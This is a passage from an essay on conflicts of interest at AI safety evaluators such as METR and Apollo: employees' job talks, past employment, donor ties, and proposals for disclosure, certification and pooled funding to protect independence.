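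The job talks probably fail this test. A US federal employee who assessed a company while negotiating a job there would be committing a crime. METR deserves some credit for disclosing the talks, and Bak-Coleman's account of them relies on those disclosures. But disclosure only makes readers aware of the conflict of interest without removing it. METR could have taken the evaluator off the assessment.

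Past employment is a less clear case. A reasonable person might not mind a former OpenAI employee assessing Anthropic, but might object if the same person assessed OpenAI safeguards they had helped build. It would also matter how recently they had left and whether they still owned shares.

METR's test covers staff but not funders, who are Bak-Coleman's main concern. He asks how people would feel about a group called "Cleaner Futures" that assessed oil companies and was funded by a charity tied to the industry. Most would trust it less. The comparison is imperfect because many donors to AI safety say they fear the technology, so an evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate a danger. A donor with shares in one developer might also welcome findings that hurt that developer's rivals. A reasonable outsider could therefore suspect bias in either direction, and would at least want to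 know who the donors were and what they owned.

METR decides for itself what a reasonable person would think, but it could test its judgment by showing several hundred people the same report, giving a random half of them a list of the evaluators' ties, and comparing how much each group trusts the findings. This would measure only how independent METR appears, so an honest evaluator might still do badly.

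### Replies to the criticism

The most practical reply is that there are too few experts without such ties. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, and would rather disclose and manage the conflicts. This is a good argument for hiring people who used to work for developers, but a poor one for letting someone assess a company while discussing a job there, since removing one person for a few months causes little disruption.

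The shortage matters less if outsiders can learn the work well enough. The close evaluator in the invented example at the start, with a *d* of 0.60, fully reported 42% of serious flaws. An evaluator with no ties and an *r* of 0.95 would match that with a *d* of about 0.44, so newcomers could find about a quarter fewer flaws and protect the public equally well. Kalkar and colleagues want public investment in training and certification, and teams that include people from other fields. These measures could produce such evaluators, but the institutions to certify them do not exist yet.

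Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his argument is about the structure and how the public sees it, whatever the individuals intend. Selling shares removes one motive, but it leaves the friendships and shared beliefs that Kwak's theory of cultural capture describes.

Bak-Coleman documents connections but has not shown that any of them changed a finding. METR's criticism of Anthropic and Apollo's criticism of OpenAI are weak evidence that they did not. But the patent examiners' leniency towards their future employers shows that the prospect of a job can influence an assessment.

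The Forum could easily fix several of the gaps by asking about recent jobs, past consulting and current talks about new jobs. Funding is harder to change. Evaluators who charge fees, as Apollo does, depend less on donors but more on developers. A compulsory pooled fund would reduce both kinds of dependence, but it would not change evaluators' friendships.
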